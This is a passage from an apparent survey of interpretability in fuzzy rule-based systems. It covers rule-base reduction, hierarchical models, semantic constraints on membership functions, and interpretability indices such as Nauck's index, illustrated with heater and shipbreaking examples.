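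Many of the replies attacked a different part of the article, a proof that fuzzy logic allows only two degrees of truth if it keeps a certain law of ordinary logic. Fuzzy logicians answered that they had never accepted that law. The two sides mostly agreed on the facts about the size of controllers but disagreed about the cause. Berenji, who worked on intelligent control at NASA's Ames Research Center, argued that controllers needed few rules because they were fuzzy, with each term covering a wide range of values and the system filling in the gaps between rules. He also denied that all fuzzy controllers were shallow, citing a helicopter controller in which one level's results fed into the next.

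Berenji was right about systems with few inputs. The heater's three rules produce a continuous curve, whereas rules with sharp boundaries and fixed settings would need ten steps to stay within 5 percentage points of it. But smooth transitions reduce only the number of terms each input needs. Even with two terms per input, the fewest that can distinguish anything, each additional input doubles the size of the grid.

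Dubois, Prade and Smets named several expert systems that used fuzzy methods for tasks such as medical diagnosis and factory scheduling. These are counterexamples to Elkan's claim that such systems were missing, but they are not evidence that people could read a large fuzzy rule base. Klir and Yuan replied that simple fuzzy controllers approximate a control function and do not explicitly use fuzzy logic. This nearly concedes Elkan's point that the controllers' success did not come from the logic. Much later, Serchuk rejected the distinction between controllers and expert systems as unfounded in *Elkan’s ‘Paradox’ and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, but also held that supporters of fuzzy logic still had to show why it was the right tool for vagueness and uncertainty.

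### Cutting the rule base down

Casillas and colleagues surveyed the many ways researchers had developed by 2003 to shrink a rule base. The most direct is to use fewer inputs. But with five terms per input, going from ten inputs to nine still leaves 1,953,125 rules, and a model can have no more than two inputs if it is to have fewer than 100 rules. A program can also drop an input from some rules and keep it in others, as the dyeing expert did by writing "any" for time.

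Dropping an input can leave rules with the same conditions but different conclusions. If someone removed time from the whole dyeing table, rules 1 and 4 could be merged harmlessly because they give the same result. Rules 2, 6 and 7 would all apply to a medium temperature with plenty of dye, but rule 6 gives a "medium" yield and the other two give "high". Merging these three would simplify the table, but it would no longer show that a short bath gives a weaker colour.

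Programs can also merge fuzzy sets that are nearly the same. Casillas and colleagues recommend measuring the similarity of two sets A and B by comparing their degrees at a series of points:

S(A, B) = Σ min(μ_A, μ_B) / Σ max(μ_A, μ_B)

Identical sets score 1, and sets that do not overlap score 0. If A has degrees of 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 at five temperatures and B has 0, 0.4, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the similarity is 1.8/2.2, or 0.82. A program that merges such similar pairs can restore a shared vocabulary to a system in which every rule has its own curves. It can then merge rules whose conditions have become identical.

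Another approach is to rank the rules and delete the least important. One common method records how strongly each rule applies to each training example and calculates how much of the prediction error each rule removes. This method can rank redundant rules highly, so later versions also compare each rule with those already chosen. Designers usually choose how many rules to keep by rule of thumb. The ranking also depends on how common each situation is in the data. A rule for a rare but dangerous state of a boiler applies to few examples and removes little of the total error, so a program may delete it even though an engineer would consider it one of the most important.

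A more radical method replaces each rule that has several conditions with separate rules that have one condition each. Ten inputs with five terms each then need only 50 rules. But if the system averages the rules' conclusions, each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others, so the model can't represent a dye that works only in a hot bath.

### Splitting one rule base into several

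A hierarchical fuzzy system keeps all the inputs but divides the work among several small rule bases. Hüllermeier gives the basic form for three inputs:

f(x, y, z) = g(x, h(y, z))

One rule base, h, combines y and z into an intermediate variable, and a second, g, combines that variable with x. If every rule base takes two inputs, d inputs require d − 1 rule bases. With five terms for every variable, including the intermediate ones, a system with ten inputs needs 9 × 25 = 225 rules, whereas a single rule base covering all ten would need 9,765,625.

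However, the first rule base reduces y and z to a single number, so the second cannot treat two cases differently if they have the same number and the same x. The reader also has to understand the intermediate variable. A heater could combine temperature and humidity into "discomfort", which people would recognise. If it combined humidity with the price of electricity, no everyday word would describe the result, and the next rule might begin "if intermediate variable 1 is medium". Hüllermeier notes that hierarchical systems are hard to design, may be even less interpretable than flat ones, and are not widely used.

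### Predicting which ships will be scrapped

*Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid these problems. Dutch inspectors want to contact shipping companies before old ships end up on South Asian beaches, where workers break them up in hazardous conditions. The inspectors have to explain to a company why they chose it, so the researchers made interpretability their main design goal.

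The data had 15 inputs, including a ship's age, type, length and engine power. If each input had three terms, a flat grid would have 14,348,907 rules. With help from people who knew the field, the researchers grouped the inputs into six intermediate variables with familiar names, such as "length", "size" and "carrying capacity". Their hierarchy had 507 rules, 243 of them in the final rule base, which combines nine ship types with three terms each for age, size and propulsion (9 × 3 × 3 × 3). A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, then learned the rules and the input curves.

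The researchers compared the result with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and with a single small decision tree. They translated the results into a typical year with 500 ships, 50 of which owners scrap:

| Model | Ships flagged | Scrapped ships found | Accuracy | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy hierarchy | 280 | 40 | 48.7% | 0.33 |
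| Random forest | 36 | 29 | 94.5% | 0.77 |
| Decision tree | 33 | 17 | 90.5% | 0.44 |

Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a program that never flagged a ship would score about 89%. The fuzzy model found the most scrapped ships, but it flagged more than half the fleet, and 280 ships chosen at random would include about 28 of the 50. The last column shows how well each model finds scrapped ships without false alarms across all thresholds, and random guessing scores 0.11. By this measure, even a decision tree with eight rules did better than the fuzzy model with 507. The researchers blame the low accuracy largely on the data, which are unbalanced and leave out changes over time. But the other models used the same data, so the gap must come from the fuzzy model's design or training.

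The rules are also harder to understand than the familiar names suggest. The explanation for one ship that the model correctly identified consists of seven rules, one from each rule base. One rule concludes that "length" is low because the ship's overall length is large and its length between perpendiculars, a standard measure of the hull, is medium. Another concludes that "size" is low although the ship's tonnage is large. The designers chose these names, but the algorithm learned the rules that determine what they mean. As with the heater's labels, a low prediction error would not be evidence that a ship with low "length" is short.

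Three of the six intermediate variables change value between one rule and the next. For example, "carrying capacity" is "low" in the conclusion of one rule but "medium" in the condition of the rule that uses it. This is probably because each rule base passes on a number that reflects all the rules that applied, while the explanation shows only one of those rules.

The printed rules did have the practical advantage that a designer could find and edit a rule they thought was wrong. For example, the researchers found that, for one type of propulsion, greater age made the model less likely to predict scrapping. They did not test the explanations with inspectors, but they thought seven rules would probably be too complex for people without technical training. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, to remove the less important conditions, which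 reduced the explanation to four rules, or two in a shorter version. An inspector given the two-rule version would read a rule that the model does not contain, because the final rule refers directly to length and engine power, while the model's own rule refers to size and propulsion.

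## Formal conditions for keeping the words meaningful

Even a short rule base will mislead its readers if tuning has changed what its words mean. In the late 1990s researchers began to write down the conditions that membership functions must meet for everyday words to fit them, and to make learning programs respect those conditions. *Semantic constraints for membership function optimization* (de Oliveira, 1999) proposes a list of such conditions and turns them into mathematical constraints on training. De Oliveira's companion paper, *Towards neuro-linguistic modeling* (1999), explains that backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, cannot by itself guarantee membership functions that people can put into words.

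The method adds penalties to the prediction error, according to Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*. Instead of minimising the error J alone, the program minimises

J + K₁J₁ + K₂J₂

Here J₁ penalizes values that no word covers well, and J₂ penalizes words whose curves are too alike. The weights K₁ and K₂ determine how much each fault counts. If they are small, the program will accept a bad curve whenever it reduces the error enough, so penalties make drift less likely but don't rule it out.

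### What a reader expects of a word

Mencar and Fanelli found no agreement on which constraints designers should adopt (*Interpretability constraints for fuzzy information granulation*, 2008). The six in this table are among the best known, and each reflects something readers normally take for granted.

| Constraint | Formula | What the reader expects |
|---|---|---|
| Normality | μ(x) = 1 for at least one x | Every word has a perfect example |
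| Convexity | μ(y) ≥ min(μ(x), μ(z)) whenever x < y < z | If 5 °C and 15 °C are both cold, so is 10 °C |
| Distinguishability | min(μ_A(x), μ_B(x)) stays low at every x | Different words mean different things |
| Coverage | at every x, some term has μ(x) ≥ ε | Some word fits every temperature reasonably well |
| Order | cold ≤ warm ≤ hot | "Warm" lies between "cold" and "hot" |
| Few terms | number of terms ≤ 7 or 9 | The vocabulary is small enough to remember |

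The heater whose rule for "warm" has a weight of 0.5 violates normality, because no temperature is more than half warm. Convexity requires only that a curve never fall and then rise again, not that it have a particular curvature, so triangles and bell curves both pass. A fuzzy set that included 5 °C and 25 °C but not 15 °C would fail, and no ordinary word for temperature would fit it.

Researchers measure distinguishability in several ways, and the formula in the table uses the value that best fits both words. In the original heater, "cold" and "warm" cross at 10 °C, where each has degree 0.5. In the heater tuned on the sunlit thermometer, "warm" and "hot" cross at 31 °C with degree 0.75, so a room at 31 °C is a fairly good example of both.

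Another measure describes each curve by its centre c and width σ and calculates the distance between the two pairs of numbers:

D = √((c_A − c_B)² + (σ_A − σ_B)²)

Khaled and colleagues rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1 and aimed for a distance of 0.4 to 0.5 between neighbouring curves. Ordinary ANFIS training on nine data sets produced average distances of 0.08 to 0.16, so tuning can easily make curves overlap even without a misleading thermometer. But the measure also counts differences in width, so a narrow curve and a wide one that both peak at 20 °C could score as distinguishable, though a reader would struggle to find two different words for them.

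Coverage fails badly in the tuned heater. At 17 °C, "cold" and "hot" each apply only to degree 0.15, and "warm" does not apply at all. At 40 °C no word applies, so the program would have to divide by zero to calculate the weighted average.

The threshold ε matters because bell-shaped curves never reach zero. Every temperature belongs to every set to at least a tiny degree, so a condition that required only a degree above zero would always hold. Destercke, Guillaume and Charnomordic (2008), in *Building an interpretable fuzzy rule base from data using Orthogonal Least Squares*, showed how misleading a zero threshold can be when they modelled the fuel consumption of 392 cars. An existing method gave each distinct value in the training data its own bell curve, about 87 curves per input. At least one of its 20 rules applied to every test car if any positive degree counted, but to only 40% of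 them if the degree had to exceed 0.1. Their own version, with about three shared terms per input and 19 rules, covered all the test cars at both thresholds.

Distinguishability and coverage often conflict. Narrow, widely spaced curves are easy to distinguish but leave gaps, and widening them to fill the gaps makes them overlap. A scale from 0 to 1 has room for only three curves of equal width if their centres must be at least 0.4 apart. When Khaled and colleagues tried to keep the curves of 50 rules distinguishable within a fixed range, they had to give up either coverage or sensible meanings. An average distance can hide the problem. In one of their ten-rule models, trained with a penalty on the combined distances, the average was about 0.5, but some neighbouring curves bunched together and others left gaps. According to Alonso and colleagues, designers usually balance the two constraints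 by making neighbouring curves cross at a degree of 0.5.

### Seven, plus or minus two

Alonso and colleagues recommend at most nine terms per variable, and usually three to five, based on psychological studies. Destercke and colleagues set the limit at about seven, as do Guillaume and Charnomordic (2004) in *Generating an interpretable family of fuzzy partitions from data*. Both groups cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 article about "the magical number seven, plus or minus two".

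Miller discussed experiments in which people identified single stimuli, such as tones of different pitch, or repeated back a list of items they had just heard. Neither task is much like reading a rule base, where the reader can look back at the rules and already knows the order of terms such as "low", "medium" and "high". The limit on terms also applies to each variable separately, but the effort of reading depends on the whole rule base. With seven terms for each of four inputs, every variable is within the limit, but a rule base covering every combination has 2,401 rules. Three to five terms may well be a sensible choice, but these experiments cannot show that.

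### Partitions whose memberships sum to 1

One design meets several of the constraints at once. In a *standardised partition*, also called a Ruspini partition if only the first condition is required, the fuzzy sets satisfy

Σ μ_f(x) = 1 for every x

μ_f(x) = 1 for at least one x, for every term f

The original heater has such a partition. In any standardised partition of convex sets, at most two words apply at a given temperature. One of them must have a degree of at least 0.5, so coverage holds with a threshold of 0.5. Two words can never both have degrees above 0.5, so they are also distinguishable by the formula in the table.

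It is less clear why a reader should expect the degrees to add up to exactly 1. People use "cold" and "warm" without assuming that one must fall by as much as the other rises.

### A definition based on relations between words

Bodenhofer and Bauer (2005), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables*, tried to derive such conditions from the words themselves. They observed that people know, for example, that "small" comes before "medium" and that anything large is also at least medium, even without being told which numbers the words cover. Bodenhofer and Bauer called a vocabulary interpretable if its fuzzy sets preserve relations of this kind. Alonso and colleagues describe a 2003 version of this work as the first formal definition of interpretability in the fuzzy literature.

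Let T be the set of terms, and let S be the mapping that assigns a fuzzy set to each term. Somebody first chooses relations R₁, R₂ and so on among the terms. For each relation Rᵢ, they also choose a matching relation Qᵢ among fuzzy sets. The vocabulary is interpretable, relative to these choices, if and only if for every i and all terms t₁, …, tₙ in T,

Rᵢ(t₁, …, tₙ) ⟹ Qᵢ(S(t₁), …, S(tₙ))

In other words, every chosen relation that holds among the words must also hold among their fuzzy sets.

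Bodenhofer and Bauer began with two relations, inclusion and order. Set A is included in set B if no value has a higher degree in A than in B. To define order, they used the phrases "at least" and "at most":

(at least A)(x) = the highest degree A reaches at x or below

(at most A)(x) = the highest degree A reaches at x or above

The curve for "at least warm" rises with "warm" and never comes down. "Warm" comes before "hot" if "at least warm" includes "at least hot" and "at most hot" includes "at most warm".

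They proved that, with only these relations and normal fuzzy sets, the vocabulary is interpretable exactly when the sets for "small", "medium" and "large" are in the right order. They also warned that this falls short of what people mean by interpretable, because all three words could share one fuzzy set and still meet this condition. The order relation allows ties, and nothing else in the list requires different words to have different meanings.

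### The theorem for "small", "medium" and "large"

Their second example adds "and", "or", "anything" and "empty", which makes 173 possible expressions, and includes three further kinds of requirement:

- Nothing is both small and at least medium, or both large and at most medium.
- "Small or medium" means the same as "at most medium", "medium or large" means the same as "at least medium", and everything is either at most medium or large.
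- "Small" and "large" are the ends of the scale, so "at most small" means "small" and "at least large" means "large".

If the three fuzzy sets are normal, this richer vocabulary is interpretable if and only if the sets are in the correct order, each set is convex, and their memberships sum to 1 at every value.

The proof uses definitions of "and" and "or" that differ from Zadeh's:

A and B = max(A + B − 1, 0)

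A or B = min(A + B, 1)

"At most small" means "small", so the curve for "small" never rises. Similarly, the curve for "large" never falls. Nothing is both small and at least medium, so the degrees of "small" and "medium" never add up to more than 1. Where "medium" reaches 1, "small" must therefore be 0, and it stays at 0 for all higher values because its curve never rises. By the same argument, "large" is 0 for all values below that point. At most two words then apply to any value, and their degrees add up to at most 1. But every value must be either at most medium or large, which requires a total of at least 1, so the total is exactly 1.

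Convexity follows from this. Below its peak, "medium" equals 1 minus "small", which never falls as the value increases, and above its peak it equals 1 minus "large", which never rises. Bodenhofer and Bauer also checked the converse, that the three conditions guarantee every requirement on the list.

Bodenhofer and Bauer presented the theorem as a justification for conditions that other researchers had assumed. It gives a good reason for the correct order and for convexity, but the case for degrees that sum to 1 depends on how "and" and "or" are calculated. With Zadeh's definitions, which take the smaller degree for "and" and the larger for "or", the same requirements would rule out fuzzy boundaries. Every value would have to belong fully to one word, so none could be even slightly both small and medium. Bodenhofer and Bauer chose their definitions partly because they suit partitions that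 sum to 1. A controller that uses the smallest degree for "and" in its rules would therefore need a different "and" to pass this test of its vocabulary.

### Testing the tuned heater

The theorem applies equally to "cold", "warm" and "hot". The tuned heater fails two of the three conditions:

| Temperature | Cold | Warm | Hot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 °C | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 28 °C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
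| 34 °C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 40 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals range from 0 to 1.5, so the memberships do not sum to 1. The order is also wrong. At 28 °C the room is "at least hot" to degree 1 but "at least warm" only to degree 0.5, although anything at least hot should also be at least warm. Convexity holds, because none of the curves falls and then rises again. Each curve also reaches 1, so a designer checking the curves one at a time would find nothing wrong.

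Swapping the names "warm" and "hot" would correct the order. The heater would then pass the weaker test, which requires only the correct order, even though no word describes the room well at 17 °C. It would still fail the stronger test because the swap would not change the totals.

A partition can also pass the stronger test and still be misleading. Suppose "cold" applies fully up to 30 °C and falls to 0 at 34 °C, where "warm" peaks, and "hot" applies fully from 38 °C. With straight lines between these points, the sets are normal, convex and in order, and their memberships sum to 1, yet a room at 30 °C counts as fully cold. The definition guarantees only the relations written into it, and none of them connects a word to a particular temperature.

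Alonso and colleagues list a constraint that could help, in which a designer requires certain values to be perfect examples of certain words. The freezing point of water, for instance, might have to be fully "cold". This works where people agree on what a value means. Bodenhofer and Bauer wanted to know whether fuzzy sets match human understanding, but they relied on their own intuitions about the words instead of asking readers where "cold" ends.

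### Partitions that meet the conditions from the start

A designer can prevent the program from producing bad curves instead of penalising them. Bodenhofer and Bauer proved that, once the designer has chosen the shape of the slopes, four numbers in ascending order are enough to place any three continuous curves that satisfy their theorem. The numbers mark where "cold" stops applying fully, where "warm" starts and stops applying fully, and where "hot" starts to apply fully. In the original heater they are 0, 20, 20 and 40 °C, with the middle two equal because "warm" has a single peak. Three independent trapezoids would have 12 adjustable numbers. A program that adjusts only these four numbers and keeps them in order cannot break any of the theorem's conditions.

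Recent work still has to deal with this problem. *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (2025) warns that a program can easily tune the corners of trapezoids, but that low values may then belong more to "high" than to "low". The method in *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) stores the corners of neighbouring trapezoids together so that "low", "medium" and "high" stay in order and cover the whole range.

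A program that minimises prediction error could still move the four numbers until 30 °C counted as cold. An evenly spaced grid avoids this, and *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (2026) describes it as a way to give all the rules the same distinguishable terms. However, the grid's spacing does not depend on where the data lie. Guillaume and Charnomordic's method places the curves according to the input data while keeping a standardised partition at every step.

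The method begins with many narrow triangles for each input, one for each distinct value or small cluster of values. It then merges neighbouring terms one pair at a time until only two remain. The new term's centre is a weighted average of the old centres:

c = (w_A × c_A + w_B × c_B) / (w_A + w_B)

The weight of a term is the sum of its membership degrees over all the data. Suppose four terms peak at 10, 18, 22 and 30 °C, and the middle two have weights of 30 and 10. Merging those two gives a term that peaks at their weighted average, 19 °C. The term at 10 °C then falls to 0 at 19 °C instead of 18 °C, and the term at 30 °C starts to rise at 19 °C instead of 22 °C, so the memberships still sum to 1.

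At each step the program tries merging every neighbouring pair of terms and keeps the merger that least changes the average distance between data points. This distance depends on the terms as well as the measurements. Two values that belong mainly to the same term always count as closer than two that belong mainly to different terms. The mergers produce a series of partitions, from fine to coarse. For the petal widths of 150 irises, three terms scored slightly better than two on Guillaume and Charnomordic's measure of how evenly the data fill the terms.

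The model's output does not affect where these curves lie, so the program cannot reduce prediction error by gradually changing what "warm" means. It later uses that error to decide how many terms each input needs. In a rival system for classifying Italian wines, which had no such constraints, Guillaume and Charnomordic found a curve for "large" that was hard to distinguish from the one for "medium".

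A rule base can be incomplete even when its partitions are good. When the two researchers applied their method to breast cancer diagnosis, the terms covered every value of each measurement, but the program had discarded rules that applied to few cases. For about 20% of the test cases, no remaining rule applied strongly enough to count.

The method also fits the words to the data, so their meanings may differ from a reader's own. Guillaume and Charnomordic labelled the three terms for the thickness of a clump of cells "small", "medium" and "large" after the program had placed the curves. Those labels need only describe how a clump compares with the others in the data. But most people already have an idea of what counts as a hot room, and in records from a house that is always between 18 and 24 °C, the program could place "hot" at 24 °C.

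## Numerical scores for interpretability

A designer can check one finished model against a list of conditions. But a learning program may have to choose among thousands of candidates, and researchers who say that one method gives more interpretable models than another need a way to compare the models. For both purposes, researchers turned to an *interpretability index*, a number meant to measure how interpretable a model is.

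*Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2011) sorts existing interpretability measures by whether they concern a model's structure or its meaning, and by whether they apply to the fuzzy partitions or to the rule base.

| | Fuzzy partitions | Rule base |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | number of terms, number of inputs | number of rules, number of conditions |
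| Meaning | coverage, normality, distinguishability, memberships that sum to 1 | consistency, number of rules that apply at once, cointension |

Measures of structure concern readability, and measures of meaning concern comprehensibility. For partitions, most measures of meaning are the constraints from the previous section, but a few, such as the GM3M index, compare the tuned curves with the original ones. A rule base is consistent if rules with similar conditions have similar conclusions. Rules 2 and 6 of the dyeing table do not meet this requirement.

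### Counting rules and conditions

The simplest index is the number of rules, R. Another is the total rule length, which adds up the conditions in all the rules:

total rule length = n₁ + n₂ + … + n_R

Here nᵢ is the number of conditions in rule i. The dyeing table has 8 rules and 21 conditions, since "any" does not count as a condition. A full grid for the same three inputs would have 12 rules and 36 conditions. Gacto and colleagues consider the total length more complete than the number of rules because it reflects both how many rules there are and how long they are.

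Neither count reflects how the rules interact. *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025) proposes translating a fuzzy classifier into equivalent rules with sharp boundaries and counting those instead. Two fuzzy rule bases of nearly the same size can need very different numbers of sharp rules. In the worst case, N fuzzy rules need N × 2^(N−1) sharp rules, which is 12 for three fuzzy rules and 5,120 for ten. The usual number is much lower.

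### Nauck's index

Nauck, who had recommended against rule weights, combined several measures into one index for fuzzy classifiers. Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues, in *Interpretability Indices for Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, describe it as one of the two most common indexes. It is the product of three factors, and the closer the result is to 1, the more interpretable the model is supposed to be:

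Nauck's index = comp × cov × part

- **comp** is the number of output terms (or classes, in a classifier) divided by the total rule length. It is 1 if each output has a single rule with a single condition, and it shrinks as the rule base grows.
- **cov** measures how well the terms cover each input. At every value x, the program adds up the membership degrees of the p terms to get h(x). The score at x is h(x) if the sum is at most 1, and (p − h(x)) / (p − 1) if it is more, so both gaps and excessive overlap lower it. The program averages the score over the input's range and then over all inputs.
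- **part** is 1 / (p − 1), averaged over the inputs, so a smaller vocabulary scores higher.

The original heater has three rules with one condition each and three different settings, so comp is 3/3, or 1. Its memberships always sum to 1, so cov is 1. With three terms, part is 1/2, and the index is 0.5.

Now suppose someone builds a heater controller with only two rules: if the temperature is cold, set the heater to 100%, and if it is hot, set it to 0%. A temperature's degree of "cold" is 1 up to 30 °C and falls in a straight line to 0 at 34 °C, while its degree of "hot" rises from 0 to 1 over the same four degrees. Someone who saw only the rules would expect the heater to be nearly off in a room at 28 °C, but it would run at full power.

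| | Original heater | Heater tuned on the sunlit thermometer | Short heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total rule length | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| comp | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cov | 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| part | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Nauck's index | 0.5 | 0.31 | 1 |

The short heater has a perfect score, twice that of the original, although its words are badly misleading. The index works better than a plain count for the tuned heater, whose gaps and overlaps reduce cov to 0.63. But putting "warm" and "hot" in their proper order would leave the score at 0.31, because the calculation does not use the names.

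The index also depends on choices that have little to do with how easy a model is to understand. Razak and colleagues applied it to a controller that balances a seesaw using four inputs. As a single grid of 81 rules, the controller has 324 conditions and an index of 0.011. They split it into three rule bases of nine rules each. Two of these score 0.083. The third has the same number of rules and conditions but scores 0.194 because it has seven output terms instead of three. In a classifier the number of classes is fixed, but the designer of a controller could raise comp simply by adding output terms.

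To score the whole hierarchy, Razak and colleagues took a weighted average of the three indexes, with more weight on the rule bases that come first. The result was 0.120 when two rule bases fed into a third and 0.102 when all three formed a chain. Both are about ten times the score of the single grid, as the researchers had expected. But the average doesn't reflect the hierarchy's total size. A hierarchy of 100 such rule bases, each with an index of 0.083, would also score 0.083, despite having 900 rules. The score also doesn't depend on whether the intermediate variables mean anything to a reader. Razak and colleagues acknowledge that their way of combining the scores is one of several and that nobody has established what value is right for a human user.

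The other common index, the Fuzzy index, is itself the output of a hierarchical fuzzy system. Its six inputs are all counts, such as the number of rules with exactly two inputs and the average number of terms per input. A rule base for tipping a waiter, with three one-condition rules, has a Fuzzy index of 0.647 and a Nauck's index of 0.5. These scores can't be compared directly because the two scales have no common unit.

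### Testing meaning through logic

The short heater's fault is that it lacks *cointension*, a term that Alonso and colleagues take from Zadeh. Two concepts are cointensive if they refer to almost the same things. The heater's "cold" includes a room at 30 °C, which a reader would not call cold, so the two concepts are not cointensive. Alonso and colleagues hold that a fuzzy system is comprehensible only if its concepts are cointensive with the reader's.

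Specialists have used even this term in different ways. Gacto and colleagues define cointension as how closely a model's behaviour matches that of whatever it represents, which is nearer to accuracy. By their definition, a heater that reproduced its records perfectly would be cointensive even if someone had swapped all its labels.

Cointension in Alonso and colleagues' sense is hard to measure because a program has no access to what the reader means by "cold". Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2011), in *Interpretability assessment of fuzzy knowledge bases*, proposed an indirect test. They assumed that readers treat rules as logical statements and so expect ordinary laws of logic to hold, whatever else they mean by the words. They called these laws the *logical view*. A program uses the laws to simplify the rule base, then compares the simplified version's performance with the original's. The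 model passes if the two perform about equally well.

Suppose a heater has the rules "if cold and dry then 100%", "if cold and damp then 100%" and "if warm then 40%". If air is always either dry or damp, a reader will conclude that the first two rules amount to "if cold then 100%". Whether she is right depends on the curves for "dry" and "damp". The table compares the original rules with the simplified ones at 10 °C, where "cold" and "warm" both have degree 0.5. It uses multiplication for "and" and the weighted average for the output.

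| Degree of "dry" | Degree of "damp" | Heater with original rules | Heater with simplified rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 70% |

In the second case, neither word describes the air well, so the two rules for cold rooms lose most of their strength and the rule for warm rooms mostly determines the output. A reader who reasoned correctly from the printed words would get the wrong answer.

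Mencar and colleagues applied the test to existing fuzzy classifiers that different methods had learned from one benchmark data set. Some failed, although their structure would have qualified them as interpretable. This is direct evidence that a model can score well on structural counts and still not behave as its rules suggest. In *Assessment of semantic cointension of fuzzy rule-based classifiers in a medical context*, Castiello, Fanelli and Mencar later applied the same approach to structurally simple classifiers that predict the course of a kidney disease.

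Failing the test is more informative than passing it. The short heater passes because its two rules cannot be simplified, so both versions are identical. Any model that passes would still pass if someone swapped "cold" and "hot" throughout. The logical view therefore tests whether a reader can reason with the words, but not whether the words apply to the temperatures the reader has in mind. Comparing overall performance can also miss differences, since two classifiers with the same accuracy may make mistakes on different cases.

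### Rules that apply together

Another group of scores measures how much the rules interact. The simplest is the average number of rules that apply at once. Alonso and colleagues also describe a co-firing index, which is based on which rules apply together. Researchers developed it alongside *fingrams*, diagrams that show a rule base as a network, with a point for each rule and lines between rules that apply to the same examples.

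Pancho, Alonso and colleagues, in *Interpretability analysis of fuzzy association rules supported by fingrams*, give a formula for the strength of such a line. Their version is for association rules, which record what tends to occur together in a set of data:

m_ij = 1 − Σ |F_i(x) − F_j(x)| / Σ F_i(x)

F_i(x) is the degree to which rule i applies to example x, and the sums run over the examples to which rule i applies. If rule i applies to two examples to degrees 0.8 and 0.6, and rule j applies to the same examples to degrees 0.6 and 0.2, the strength from i to j is 1 − 0.6/1.4, or about 0.57. If the two rules apply equally to every example, the strength is 1.

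Pancho and colleagues used the formula on 31 rules about chairs, which a program had learned from ratings of how feminine each chair looked. Two of the rules differed only in whether the distance between the chair's legs had to be "very low" or "low". The strength between them was 1, so they applied to the same chairs to the same degree. The difference between the two phrases had no effect in these data, although a reader would naturally take "very low" to be stricter. The researchers treated such pairs as candidates for merging. Such pairs also reveal a problem with the vocabulary that a count of rules or terms would not.

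However, a low level of interaction does not mean that the words are right. In the original heater, two rules apply at nearly every temperature. In the short heater, which is the misleading one, two rules apply only between 30 and 34 °C. An average of 1.1 rules apply over its whole range, so it again scores as easier to understand. The two kinds of score for rule bases also measure different things. *An empirical study on interpretability indexes through multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* uses the average number of rules to estimate how easy a rule base is to comprehend, and a logical view index to estimate how closely it follows the laws of logic.

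### Whether a method gives the same rules twice

Hüllermeier had warned that a different sample of data could produce different fuzzy sets. Mencar and Castiello turned this concern into a score in *Descriptive Stability of Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* (2021). *Descriptive stability* is the average similarity between the models that one learning method produces from slightly different data about the same thing. Unlike the other indexes, it rates the learning method rather than a single model.

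The program compares two models by averaging the similarity of their vocabularies and the similarity of their rules. The vocabulary score gives equal weight to how many variables the models share, how many terms they share for those variables, and how closely the curves for the shared terms overlap. For the rule score, the program pairs each rule in the smaller rule base with one in the larger, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. It then divides that total by the number of rules in the larger rule base, so unmatched rules lower the score. Within each pair, the conditions and the conclusion count equally.

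Mencar and Castiello tested three methods on three standard data sets, using ten-fold cross-validation, which researchers normally use to estimate accuracy. They divide the data into ten parts and train ten models, leaving out a different part each time, so any two models share eight-ninths of their training examples. One method learned a fuzzy decision tree and turned it into rules. The second did the same and then simplified the rules to make them more interpretable. The third, FURIA, aimed mainly at accuracy.

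| Data | Fuzzy decision tree | Simplified fuzzy decision tree | FURIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer styles | 0.902 | 0.850 | 0.760 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 0.832 | 0.675 | 0.683 |
| Wine | 0.873 | 0.694 | 0.692 |

On all three data sets, simplifying the rules made the method less stable. Mencar and Castiello suggest that a small change matters more when a model has few parts. Someone who chose a method by counting rules would tend to prefer the simplified version, even though its description depends more on which examples happened to be in the data.

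Even the most stable method sometimes gave quite different descriptions. Its ten models of beer styles included one pair with a similarity of 0.999, which differed only by slight shifts in their curves. The least similar pair scored 0.736. One of these models had 29 rules and the other 24, and "high" bitterness peaked at about 102 in one and 146 in the other. One identified a barleywine by its amber colour, low bitterness and very high strength, while the other used only the amber colour and a strength of "label6".

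By Mencar and Castiello's formula, these two rules are 78% similar because they share a conclusion, a colour and two of three variables. Yet nobody could understand "label6" without looking at its curve. A score of 0.7 is therefore not obviously good, and comparing methods is more informative than the scores themselves. The formula can also be too strict, since it treats synonyms as completely different terms. It also measures stability rather than correctness, so a method that produced the short heater every time would score 1.

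### Why counts became dominant

Gacto and colleagues classified work published between 1995 and 2010 and found that most of it used counts of rules, conditions, terms or inputs. They found no widely accepted measures for meaning. Alonso and colleagues likewise describe structural indexes as "by far the most popular ones", and the number of rules as the most widely used.

Rule counts are attractive because two people who count the rules in a model will get the same number, without having to agree on what "cold" means or ask anyone to read the rules. A program can also calculate the count almost instantly for every candidate in a long search, and a researcher can put it in a table next to the prediction errors of rival methods. Scores for meaning have to represent something about the reader, so Alonso and colleagues consider them inherently subjective and hard to formalise.

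These are good reasons to report counts, but they do not make a count a measure of understanding. Gacto and colleagues reason that the number of rules can be considered a good measure of a rule base's complexity because so many researchers use it, and they expect measures of meaning to gain acceptance through use in the same way. But popularity shows only that a measure is convenient. Counts are most useful for comparing two models of the same problem that share a fixed vocabulary and differ in their number of rules. When a program can also change the vocabulary, as it did with the short heater, a lower count may come with a loss of meaning.

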